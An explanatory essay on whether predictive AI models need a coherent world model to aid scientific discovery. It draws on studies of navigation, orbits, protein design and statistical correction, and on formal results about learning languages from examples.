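# Language models as tools for scientific discovery, and whether they need a coherent world model

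## The hope, and what a world model is

Language models are large neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. Researchers now train networks in much the same way on proteins, genomes and planetary orbits. They also use general-purpose language models to carry out research, giving them access to software and laboratories. The hope behind this work is that because these models do so much with language, perhaps the same tools could serve other parts of science, as Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (November 2024). Rambachan added that whether the models learn coherent world models is "very important" for anyone who hopes to make new discoveries this way. A world model, in this sense, is an account of the states a system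 can be in and how one state leads to the next.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen, Rambachan and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of building a navigation tool. An engineer can map every street and search the map for a route, or collect turn-by-turn directions from many trips and train a network to predict the next turn. If the training fully succeeds, the network contains a map of the streets, though nobody drew one. They gave this as the reason scientists use language models for proteins, genetics and chemistry, where data are plentiful but nobody has a complete model of the underlying system.

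The hope has since become government policy in the United States. The White House's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directs the Department of Energy to build a platform on federal scientific datasets, with foundation models for a range of sciences and AI agents that test hypotheses. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Peter Chang, a graduate student there, says that people working on such projects gather a lot of data from one field, train a predictive model on it and hope that the model picks up "some knowledge of the domain itself".

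### Turning a science into sequences

A token is one item from a fixed list, such as a word or part of a word. In next-token prediction, the network receives the beginning of a sequence and gives every token on the list a probability of coming next. If it gave the token that actually came next probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The training program adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over millions or billions of tokens. Most language models are transformers, networks in which each prediction can draw directly on any earlier token within a fixed window.

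The tokens in this procedure don't have to be words. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write each of the 20 standard ones as a letter, so a protein is already a string of tokens. Many protein models learn by filling in hidden letters anywhere in the chain, which is similar to next-token prediction. For the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues wrote each ride as one token each for the origin and destination, followed by a series of compass directions and a token marking the end of the trip.

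Orbits are harder to turn into tokens, because positions are continuous and the set of tokens is finite. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets moving around suns and recorded their coordinates at regular intervals. They divided the range of each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units, into 7,000 bins. An astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so each bin is about two million kilometres wide. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule, which puts a coordinate *x* in bin (*x*/50 + 1) × 3,500, rounded down. With the Sun at the centre, a planet one unit to its right gets the tokens 3,570 for *x* and 3,500 for *y*, and an orbit becomes a list of such pairs. The network receives the bin numbers as arbitrary labels, so at the start of training it has no information that bins 3,570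 and 3,571 are adjacent.

Developers train a foundation model once on broad data and then adapt it to many tasks, usually by fine-tuning, which means further training on a small dataset for the new task. A scientific foundation model learns from the data of a science. Many different patterns fit a small dataset equally well, and a learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to settle on. Vafa, Chang and colleagues used this bias as their evidence, because a network that has learned how planets move should, after a few examples, settle on patterns that depend on masses, positions and velocities.

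Cases outside the range of the training data are out of distribution. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a system that had learned to play Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bats a ball at bricks. The system's performance collapsed when researchers shifted the paddle vertically by a few pixels, a change that would hardly affect a human player.

### States and rules

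One of the smallest worlds in this literature is a counter on a row of five squares. The counter starts on square 1 and cannot leave the row at either end. The states are the five squares. The rules for each move are that "right" adds one to the square's number, "left" subtracts one and "stay" changes nothing. A network in training receives only the list of moves. Keyon Vafa, the lead author of both studies, compared this to hearing a frog on a row of lily pads call out each jump and having to work out the pads.

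A world model of the row maps any list of moves to the square where it ends. "Right, right, left" ends on square 2, and so does "stay, right, stay". Because both lists lead to the same square, the same moves can follow them. In general, a system's state is the set of facts that determine what can happen next. For planets around a sun, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

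Researchers disagree about whether to define a network's world model by its behaviour or by its internal activity. Vafa, Chen and colleagues use behaviour, so a network has recovered the row of squares if the lists of moves it can produce are exactly the legal ones. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a programmer could store every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe in a table, together with the resulting board. The program would predict perfectly, but they find it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. They require that a simple function can recover the state from the network's internal activity. To find such a function, researchers train a probe, a small predictor that reads off, say, the position on a board. A successful probe shows that the information is present. To test whether the network uses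 it, researchers perform an intervention, in which they alter the internal activity and check whether the output changes to match.

The phrase also has an older and broader use. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality and tries out actions there first. Engineers who work on robots and video build learned simulators along similar lines. *World Models* (2026), a survey of that field, defines a world model as a predictor of how an environment changes in response to an agent's actions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) finds no consensus on what such a system should predict or how to build one. The debate over discovery is mostly about the states and rules implicit in a trained predictor, and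 these simulators are relevant to it only when a study uses one.

### Accurate, coherent, true

A model is accurate if it predicts well on the cases someone has tested, but it can do so for poor reasons. Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant and did well on pictures like those it was trained on. Its developers then noticed that it tended to label a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in their data.

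A model is coherent if all its answers fit one set of states and rules, however the question is worded and however the system reached its state. Suppose a counter starts on square 1 in a row of five, and a network allows at most three further moves to the right after "right, right, left", but four after "stay, right, stay". The first answer is correct for a counter on square 2 and the second for a counter on square 1, although both lists of moves end on square 2. A test that checked only whether the network's preferred next move was legal could miss this, since a move to the right is legal from both squares. Quanta Magazine uses the common name "bags of heuristics" for networks like this, which have many separate rules of thumb that work in particular situations and may contradict one another.

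Coherence also doesn't guarantee truth. Imagine a network that behaves in every respect as if the row had six squares instead of five. Its answers never conflict, and it makes no error on any list of up to four moves, because the counter cannot get past square 5 that quickly. The mistake appears only when the counter stands on square 5 and the network allows another step to the right. If every test used short lists, the network would pass them all despite having the length of the row wrong.

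### From Kepler to Newton

Researchers who ask whether prediction can lead to understanding often turn to the history of astronomy. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and could predict planetary positions precisely. Decades later Isaac Newton proposed that any two bodies attract each other with a force *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation yield Kepler's ellipses and also apply to cannonballs, tides and satellites. "What Newton offered was ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks," Vafa told MIT. Vafa draws the same contrast in biology, between centuries of selective breeding and Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance.

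A planet of mass *m* that takes time *T* to complete a circular orbit of radius *r* needs an inward pull of 4π²*mr*/*T*². By Newton's law, the gravity of a sun of mass *M* supplies *GMm*/*r*². Setting the two equal gives *T*² = 4π²*r*³/(*GM*). Kepler had already found that *T*² is proportional to *r*³. Newton's equation also includes the sun's mass, so unlike Kepler's rule, it can be used to calculate how long an orbit would take if that mass were different. Around a sun five percent heavier than ours, a planet at Earth's distance would complete its year about nine days sooner.

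Mitchell borrows a question of this kind from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who ranks models by the questions they can help answer. A look-up table returns only stored answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be next month. Predicting what would happen if the Sun were heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity. In these terms, Newton's theory was a simulator, an advance on Kepler's excellent orrery.

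The analogy is imperfect because Kepler's ellipses were already one compact account of all the planets, so a network can be as accurate as Kepler without being as coherent. Liu and colleagues trained transformers that reached what they call a coherent Keplerian world model. The network fits an ellipse to the earlier positions and continues the curve, without computing a force. Such a model is consistent and very accurate but not exactly true, because an ellipse is exact only for a single planet and its sun, and real planets also pull on one another.

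### Five uses of a model in science

Scientists use trained models to make predictions, substitute for experiments, propose candidates, and carry out investigations as agents. They also examine models to find out what the models have learned. These uses differ in how soon the output gets an external check, which is a test that does not rely on the model.

Weather forecasting is the clearest case of prediction. Google DeepMind's cyclone model, which the company made freely available in August 2026, can give an extra day of warning, according to the company's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that when Hurricane Isaias formed that autumn, conventional models at first predicted it would move toward southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western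 Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore in early October. Forecasters learn within days whether such a prediction was right.

A model stands in for an experiment when scientists use its output in place of a measurement. The best-known example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that the AlphaFold database has predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Laboratories have measured only a small fraction of these, so a biologist who looks up one of the others usually has nothing to compare the prediction with.

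A model that proposes candidates can be useful even with a failure rate that would ruin a weather forecast, because a laboratory can test each candidate and discard the failures. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models had designed small proteins to bind to five chosen targets. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a partner laboratory tested 322 designs and 35 showed evidence of binding. Testing the roughly nine in ten that failed took laboratory time. The model produced the shapes and sequences by reasoning and writing ordinary code, though specialist biology software still handled some key steps.

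Researchers can also examine the inside of a trained model for regularities it has learned. Liu and colleagues did this with their orbit predictors, and when they limited a transformer to the most recent positions, they found gravitational forces represented inside it. They knew which law to look for, but someone studying a model of a poorly understood system would have no known law to compare it with.

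The remaining use is to hand much of the investigation to an agent, a language model that acts over many steps with tools, for example by choosing experiments and revising hypotheses. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which its model Claude received a set of target proteins and chose for itself which openly available design programs to install and run. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound their targets, and Claude had at least one success against 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. Any world model of protein binding behind those designs may have been in Claude, in the specialist programs it ran, or partly in each.

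## Why discovery is said to need a coherent world model

The laboratories that tested Claude's protein designs could measure whether each one bound its target, so it made no difference to them whether Claude had a world model of binding. The case for coherent world models concerns predictions that nobody can check so easily. Researchers rarely write the argument out in full, but it has four steps:

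1. Many different internal models fit all the cases that anyone has tested.
2. Discoveries concern cases that nobody has tested, where those models can disagree.
3. Nobody has a known answer with which to compare a prediction about such a case.
4. Scientists should therefore trust the prediction only if the model has a coherent account of how the domain works.

Researchers can test a model for coherence without knowing any right answers, because if two of its answers contradict each other, at least one is false. Coherence would not be enough for trust, since a coherent model can still be wrong, like the network that behaves as if a row of five squares had six.

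### Many models fit the same observations

Suppose an experimenter has measured a quantity *y* only twice, finding *y* = 0 at *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 at *x* = 1. The formula *y* = *x* + *kx*(*x* − 1) fits both measurements for every value of *k*. At *x* = 2 it gives 2 + 2*k*, which can be any number. Repeating the two measurements would not narrow down *k*, but one measurement at *x* = 2 would determine it.

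The same problem arises on a larger scale in machine learning. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, point out that infinitely many representations of a system, and many different equations, can fit the observations equally well. Programs that search for equations usually choose among these by preferring simple formulas, which here would mean *k* = 0. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, add that more samples cannot distinguish two mechanisms if the chosen measurement gives the same result under both. Researchers then need an intervention or a new kind of measurement whose results would differ between the two mechanisms.

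So the first step is correct, but how much a good score proves depends on the tests behind it. It proves least when the model has already seen the answers. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) asked GPT-4o to predict from short descriptions whether 10,000 bills had passed each house of the US Congress. It was right for 91.2 percent of the bills in the House of Representatives. But when they gave it the first half of each description, it completed 344 of them word for word, so it had probably memorised those. Its score was also lower than the 92.6 percent it would have got by always predicting failure, because only 7.4 percent of the bills passed the House.

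### Two kinds of untested case

If scientists check a random sample of 500 predictions from a model and find 90 percent correct, they can expect about 90 percent of the others in the same collection to be correct too, however the model works. Ludwig and colleagues, who treat the model as a black box, show that this holds as long as there is no "training leakage", meaning that the sample is no more likely than the rest of the collection to have been in the training data. Two of Ludwig's coauthors, Rambachan and Mullainathan, also worked with Vafa on the orbit study, so they helped raise the worry about world models and have described when scientists can manage without one.

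The argument is much stronger for out-of-distribution cases, and in some sciences almost all cases are out of distribution. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, notes that there are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids. The AlphaFold database contains about 200 million structures, which cover almost none of that space. A model that generates new proteins has to extrapolate into regions that its data hardly constrain, and some of its results will be wrong.

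Vafa and colleagues base their argument on the purpose of foundation models. Accurate forecasts are enough if a network only has to predict a planet's next position, but scientists also want foundation models to help with "other downstream tasks," as Chang told MIT. A network that forecasts accurately by using shortcuts specific to forecasting may not transfer to a new task, such as calculating the force on a planet. In their experiments, which later sections describe, they found networks that predicted well but had incoherent world models. Vafa said there was a long way to go "even for something like basic mechanics."

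### Prediction and explanation

Posner and colleagues accept that today's models predict very well, but they argue that discovery consists of finding explanations, and that a perfect predictor may contain none. They use a standard example from the philosophy of science, in which a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow when the Sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Either length predicts the other exactly, but only the pole's height explains the shadow's length. Sawing the pole in half halves the shadow, while shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip does not change the pole. A table of matching lengths does not contain this difference, so a network trained on such a table could not learn it.

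One proposal is that learning systems should store knowledge as reusable mechanisms. A mechanism is a function together with a list of the types of quantity it takes in and gives out. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, would be a mechanism that takes two masses and a distance and gives a force. To explain the Earth's orbit, the system would use the mass of the Sun, the mass of the Earth and the distance between them. To explain the Moon's orbit, it would use the same function with different numbers. Training would minimise the sum of three terms: the usual prediction error, a penalty for complicated variables and mechanisms, and a penalty for failing to reuse mechanisms from one system to the next. Such a system would be coherent about gravity almost by construction, because it would use one function to answer every question about it.

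Posner and colleagues propose a blueprint, and none of the ten existing methods they compare with it has all six of the properties they want. They concede that predictive models might acquire some of these abilities through scale alone, so they claim only that designing for mechanisms is the more direct route. Their argument also depends partly on what counts as a discovery. For example, a chemist who finds a molecule that blocks a virus has discovered something useful, even if nobody yet knows the mechanism.

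### Inventing new premises

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can’t jump* that language models cannot come up with the starting assumptions of a new theory. Zahavy follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in separating three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case to predict a result. Induction works out a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction proposes a cause, or a new rule, that would explain a surprising result. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction, are quickly mastering deduction and have no mechanism for abduction.

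The test case is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Before it, Newton's theory of gravity had almost no visible errors. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet they called Vulcan. A program that changed its theory only to reduce prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce. A preference for simple formulas might not have helped either, since adding a planet is a smaller change than curving space.

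Einstein imagined an observer in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Objects released in the box would appear to fall together, just as they do under gravity, so he concluded that acceleration and gravity were locally the same thing. Zahavy grants that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it could not propose those assumptions, because it has no physical experience to draw on. For the physical sciences only, Zahavy suggests connecting models to interactive simulators in which they could, for example, cut a lift's cable and observe what happens.

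This argument rests on one exceptional case, and Zahavy reports no experiment in which a model tries to make such a leap and fails. Some of the evidence concerns models' trouble with basic arithmetic in 2024, which shows little about models in late 2026. Zahavy also says that ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a hidden rule from two to five examples, require an abductive leap, so a language model that solves them already does part of what Zahavy thinks it cannot. And Einstein's clue, that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, was in physics textbooks. The case that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap is weak, though it is reasonable to doubt that predicting data better would have been enough to produce this particular theory.

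### Checking the output instead of the model

The usual reply is that scientists don't have to trust a model if they can test its output. Duede (2022) makes this point in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* using philosophers' distinction between discovery (how someone arrives at an idea) and justification (the evidence that the idea is right). If a network only helps with discovery, scientists don't need to understand how it works.

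One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometry and an algebraic quantity called its signature, *σ*. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance, so some link was likely. They then measured which inputs affected the predictions most and found three that stood out. From these they defined a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They searched for counterexamples, found some, and refined the guess into a theorem:

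|2*σ* − slope| ≤ *c* × vol × inj⁻³

Here vol and inj are two more geometric measurements of the knot, and *c* is a constant. The mathematicians proved the theorem, and the proof does not depend on the network. Computers can now check many such proofs line by line.

Duede's other example is predicting where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. Researchers scored each method by the chance that it ranks a place that had an aftershock above one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85. When the researchers compared the network's output with known physical quantities, three that geophysicists had not thought relevant explained nearly all the variation in its predictions. Geophysicists could then add those quantities to their theory and test it in the usual way.

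Duede does not extend this defence to cases where scientists treat a network's output as the finding itself, such as protein-structure prediction. In those cases, the network's opacity does matter.

The reply also depends on the cost of checking candidates. If each check costs *c* and a fraction *h* of a model's candidates are good, scientists will need 1/*h* checks on average to find a good one, at a cost of *c*/*h*. If one in 1,000 candidates is good, finding it costs $10 on average when a computer can check each candidate for one cent, but $1 million when each needs a $1,000 laboratory assay.

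A better model would raise the hit rate. At one success in ten, each find would cost ten cents with the cheap check, a saving of $9.90, and $10,000 with the assay, a saving of $990,000. If understanding raises the hit rate, a laboratory that relies on the assay therefore has a strong financial reason to want a model that understands, while a scientist with the cheap check has little reason to care. Of Claude's 1,320 protein designs, 354 bound their targets, which would come to about $3,700 per success at the same imaginary price of $1,000 an assay.

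This calculation assumes that the check makes no errors. Suppose the assay passes every good candidate but also passes one in a hundred bad candidates. Out of 100,000 candidates, 100 are good and all of them pass, along with 999 of the 99,900 bad ones. Because good candidates are so rare, even this small error rate means that only about 9 percent of the candidates that pass are good, and the laboratory needs another, independent test to pick them out. A check also cannot recover a good candidate that the model never proposed.

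Rathkopf doubts that scientists can separate discovery from justification so neatly, because they often rely on a model's output before anyone has tested it. AlphaFold 3 sometimes invents a compact shape for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. Its developers dealt with this by building a workflow in which a generator produces many candidate structures and the system ranks them, penalising overlapping atoms and rewarding loose, exposed stretches. The system also gives each region of the top-ranked structure a confidence score, so that biologists know which parts to doubt. Rathkopf argues that this workflow can be reliable even though the generator still makes mistakes.

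The developers could build those filters only because biologists already knew how such loose stretches behave. Rathkopf concludes that without comparable knowledge it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow, which is a serious limit at the frontier of a science. Direct measurement requires less knowledge, since a laboratory can find out whether a protein binds without knowing why. Scientists most need to trust the model when they have neither a theory good enough to filter its output nor an affordable way to measure the answer.

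### Correcting a flawed predictor

Scientists often want a total or an average instead of a single answer, and then they can correct for a model's mistakes without understanding them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that combines many cheap predictions with a few careful measurements. Suppose a model sorts 10,000 galaxy photographs and labels 62 percent of them as spirals. An astronomer classifies another 500 by hand, drawn at random from the same survey, and finds that the model overstates the share by 5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is the model's figure minus its average error:

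0.62 − 0.05 = 0.57

The standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance, has one part from the hand checks and one from the model's labels:

standard error = √(*s*²ₑ/500 + *s*²ₘ/10,000)

Here *s*²ₘ is the variance of the model's labels, which for a yes-or-no label with a share of 0.62 is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356. *s*²ₑ is the variance of the model's errors, which can't be calculated from the average error alone. Suppose the model wrongly labeled 45 of the 500 photographs "spiral" and 20 "not spiral". Counting these errors as +1 and −1 gives an average of 25/500 = 0.05, as required, and a variance of 65/500 − 0.05² = 0.1275. The standard error is then √(0.000255 + 0.0000236), or about 0.0167.

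So the astronomer can report 57 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3.3 points either way. The 500 hand checks alone would have given an interval of about 4.3 points either way, and matching the combined result would have taken about 880 hand checks. The model's uncorrected labels would have given 62 percent plus or minus 1 point, which looks more precise but is very probably wrong. Labelling more photographs with the model would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the hand checks.

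The correction can also make the combined estimate less precise than the hand checks alone. In this example, that would happen if the model mislabelled more than about 24 percent of the photographs, with most of the errors cancelling out. A later version of the method, *PPI++* (2023), avoids this by adjusting how much weight the predictions get.

Ludwig and colleagues show why economists need this kind of correction. They had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news, using nine prompts for each model, and related the labels to stock returns. The size and even the direction of the estimated relationship depended on the model and prompt. Even highly accurate labels can bias the estimate if their errors are related to the thing under study. For example, if a model wrongly marked headlines as bad news more often when they were about falling stocks, it would create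 a false relationship between news and returns. Researchers can estimate that bias from a hand-checked sample and subtract it.

These methods considerably weaken the argument for world models, but only for some questions. The basic method requires the checked and unchecked items to come from the same population, although Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to some cases where the populations differ. The method also corrects only the average, so the astronomer knows that about 57 percent of the galaxies are spirals but not which of the 10,000 labels are wrong.

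### Reasoning without an explicit world model

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, suggest that the argument may start from a mistaken idea of reasoning. They write that if systems built mainly on language derive new results and find flaws in existing theories, this would suggest that reasoning does not necessarily depend on an explicit world model. They compare such reasoning to flight, which people achieved with fixed wings after centuries of trying to copy birds' flapping.

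This reply is weaker against Vafa and colleagues than it first appears, because they ask whether the model implicit in a network's behaviour is coherent, not whether the network has an explicit one. A system trained only on text could pass that test, and Jimenez and colleagues come close to saying so when they suggest that language may be a compressed representation of the world, which a network learns to navigate. The AI scientists they describe are teams of agents that write and run code, test predictions against data and criticise one another, so success would also leave open where the knowledge was, as it did with Claude's protein designs.

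They agree with Zahavy more than their conclusion suggests. They think AI is superb at working through possibilities already implicit in what people know, while human scientists at their best create new possibilities. They expect AI to succeed mainly at the first kind of work, where results are often easier to check.

### Which uses of models the argument applies to

The argument is weak for predictions that can soon be checked and are made under conditions that stay much the same. Weather forecasters, for example, can judge a model by its record. But as Rathkopf points out, a good record supports future forecasts only if future conditions resemble past ones in the ways that matter, and forecasters need some knowledge of the atmosphere to judge that. The argument is stronger for a forecast for a much warmer climate, because the record contains no such cases and it may take decades to check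 the forecast.

The argument for a coherent world model applies most directly when a model's output replaces an experiment, because the aim is to avoid making the measurement. Confidence scores help if scientists have tested them on similar cases. A hand-checked sample can correct a statistic about thousands of predicted protein structures, but it doesn't protect a biologist who needs one particular structure from an error in that structure.

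A language model that proposes candidates for testing mostly doesn't need a coherent world model. A confirmed discovery is just as true if the world model is poor, though the search takes more time and resources. The increase may be trivial if candidates are easy to check.

Posner and colleagues warn that researchers who look inside a model for new laws are interpreting the model and not the world, so a regularity found in an incoherent model may tell scientists nothing about nature. It can still be a useful hint, as with the knots, if someone tests it independently. A model can also provide one kind of evidence without resembling its subject. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, consider the claim that nobody could learn complex grammar from ordinary speech without strong inborn linguistic biases. If a language model learned such grammar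 under comparable conditions and without those biases, that would be evidence against the claim, even if the model worked nothing like a human brain.

Agents combine several of these uses, so the argument applies to some parts of their work and not to others. A laboratory can test the protein an agent designs, but it is harder to test the agent's choice of what to measure, or its decision to dismiss a strange result as noise. Yang and colleagues warn that an automated workflow can pursue a badly framed question more efficiently without getting better at detecting that the question is wrong.

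## Theorems on what prediction can and cannot teach

Several theorems address whether learning to predict well always produces a coherent world model. If it did, scientists would have little reason to worry about coherence. Most of these theorems treat a world as a language, meaning a set of strings of tokens. For the counter on a row of five squares, the language is the set of all legal lists of moves. Because the counter starts on square 1, the language includes "right, right, left" but not "left" alone.

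### Exact prediction

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the whole system, meaning it can produce all the legal sequences and no others, if and only if it predicts the valid next tokens exactly. After every legal sequence, the model must give a positive probability to each token the rules allow and zero to each token they forbid. The sizes of the positive probabilities don't matter.

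The proof uses the fact that a sequence is legal if each token in it is legal after the tokens before it. A model that allows exactly the legal next tokens at every point allows the right first tokens, then the right second tokens, and so on. It therefore allows exactly the legal sequences. Conversely, a model that allows exactly the legal continuations also allows exactly the legal next tokens, because a next token is a continuation of length one.

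This result supports the hope that a network trained on taxi rides will contain a map, because training pushes the network towards predicting the next token. But it applies only to perfect prediction, which no real network achieves. Networks also usually give every token at least a tiny probability, so researchers have to choose a threshold below which a token counts as forbidden.

### Nearly exact prediction

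A model can predict legal moves almost perfectly without encoding anything about the system. Vafa and colleagues show this with a variant of Connect 4 in which two players take turns dropping disks into a grid until it is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The grid has seven columns and, in the paper's example, 1,000 rows. Each move is a column number, and a move is illegal only if that column is full. The state is the number of disks in each column.

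Suppose a program names a column at random every time and keeps no record of the game. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 disks, so there are 1,001⁷ states, and in 1,000⁷ of them no column is full. The share of states in which the program cannot make a mistake is

(1,000/1,001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

So its move is certain to be legal in more than 99 percent of states. With only six rows, the share would be (6/7)⁷, or about 34 percent. The program has equally little information about the game in both cases, but the rules rarely forbid a move in the taller grid.

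A complete game would expose it. If the program plays both sides of the tall grid, typically no column fills up until around move 6,700 of 7,000, but illegal moves soon follow. Its chance of finishing a game without an illegal move is about one in 94 billion.

### How long it can take to tell two states apart

A finite automaton is a standard way to describe a world like the row of squares. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of tokens, a start state, a rule that gives the next state for each state and token, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a string if the string leads from the start state to an accepting state. In the row, the five squares are accepting states, and every illegal move leads to a sixth state, "reject", which no later move can leave. A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it.

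Two strings are equivalent if the same continuations are acceptable after both. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a language is regular if and only if its strings fall into a finite number of equivalence classes, and the smallest automaton for the language has one state per class. Any two states of that automaton can therefore be told apart by some continuation, possibly a long one, that is acceptable from one state and not from the other.

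Vafa and colleagues divide continuations into two useful groups. The interior of a pair of states contains the continuations that are legal from both. The boundary contains those that are legal from one state and become illegal from the other only at the last token. For squares 2 and 3 in the row of five, some examples are:

| Continuation | From square 2 | From square 3 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
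| left | ends on 1 | ends on 2 | interior |
| right, right | ends on 4 | ends on 5 | interior |
| left, left | illegal at the second move | ends on 1 | boundary |
| right, right, right | ends on 5 | illegal at the third move | boundary |

All three moves are legal from both squares, so a test of the next move cannot distinguish the squares. Of the nine possible pairs of moves, only "left, left" distinguishes them. On a row of 1,000 squares, distinguishing square 500 from square 501 takes at least 500 moves. Vafa and colleagues describe two Connect 4 boards that a four-move continuation can distinguish, although about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves cannot.

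This is consistent with the theorem on exact prediction, since the last move of a long continuation is also a next token. A model that confuses squares 2 and 3 will eventually get a next token wrong, but only after particular sequences that an ordinary test may not include. Vafa and colleagues therefore built measures that test longer continuations. On one, a model trained on random walks through Manhattan scored 100 percent when they compared continuations of a single turn, but 50 percent on the full boundary.

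### Identifying the rules from examples

In 1967 Mark Gold asked whether a learner could work out the rules of a language from examples alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe the problem as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language from a known, possibly infinite list of candidates. It reveals the strings of that language one at a time, in any order, as long as every string appears eventually. After each string the learner names a candidate. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the right one. It never sees strings labeled as outside the language, and nobody tells it whether its guesses are correct.

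Gold proved that this is impossible in general, and an example with integers shows why. Let the candidates be "all integers" and, for every starting number, "all integers from there up". The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. At some point the learner must guess "all integers from 0 up", or it would fail if that were the answer. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "all integers from −1 up", then reveals −2, and so on forever. Every integer eventually appears, so the right answer is "all integers", but the learner has been wrong infinitely many times. Guessing "all integers" from the start would not help, because if the right answer were "all integers from 0 up", no example would ever contradict the guess.

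The same is true of regular languages. Even if a learner knows that a system is some finite automaton, no method is guaranteed to identify it from legal sequences alone. Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 exactly which families of languages a learner can identify, and few natural ones qualify. Many scientific datasets, like Gold's examples, contain only positive examples. A catalogue of natural proteins, for instance, omits the chains that would fail to fold. However, real data are not selected to mislead the learner, and how often things appear in them can provide clues that Gold's learner could not rely on.

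### Producing valid strings anyway

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task so that the learner has to produce new strings from the language instead of naming it. They proved that this is possible for any countable list of candidate languages, such as the list of all regular languages. After some finite number of examples, every string the learner produces is valid and new.

Suppose the candidates are all the sequences of integers with a constant step, and the learner has seen 7 and 10. The step could be 3 or 1, but 13, 16 and 19 belong to the sequence either way. The learner can keep producing correct numbers forever without finding out the step.

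Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method also handles lists on which no new string is certain to be valid. Suppose the list begins with "all integers", "even numbers" and "multiples of four", and the answer is "even numbers". A learner that kept the first candidate until an example contradicted it would stay with "all integers" forever and might produce 3. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a candidate critical if it fits the examples and lies inside every earlier candidate that also fits. Their learner considers more of the list with each example and generates from the last critical candidate it has found. After 4, 8 and 12, this is "multiples of four", so it might produce 16, which is valid for all three candidates. If 6 appears, it drops "multiples of four" and generates even numbers.

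From some point on, the true language is critical, and any critical candidate further down the list lies inside it. Everything the learner produces is then valid, though the learner cannot determine when it has reached that point. But its output may come from an ever narrower part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe this as a tension between validity and breadth. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) summarise later work on it in a paper also titled *Language Generation in the Limit*. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a learner cannot, in general, come to generate every unseen string in the language, but Kleinberg and Wei showed that it can cover a subset with positive density.

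### Proposing candidates without knowing the rules

These results support the view that a tool can propose good candidates without a complete world model. If the language were the set of amino-acid chains that fold, a generator could in principle keep producing new ones even though no learner could work out the rules of folding from the same examples. Laboratories would still have to test the generator's proposals, since the examples don't show when it has become reliable. Its proposals might also be minor variations on known proteins, and folding is usually only one of the properties a scientist wants.

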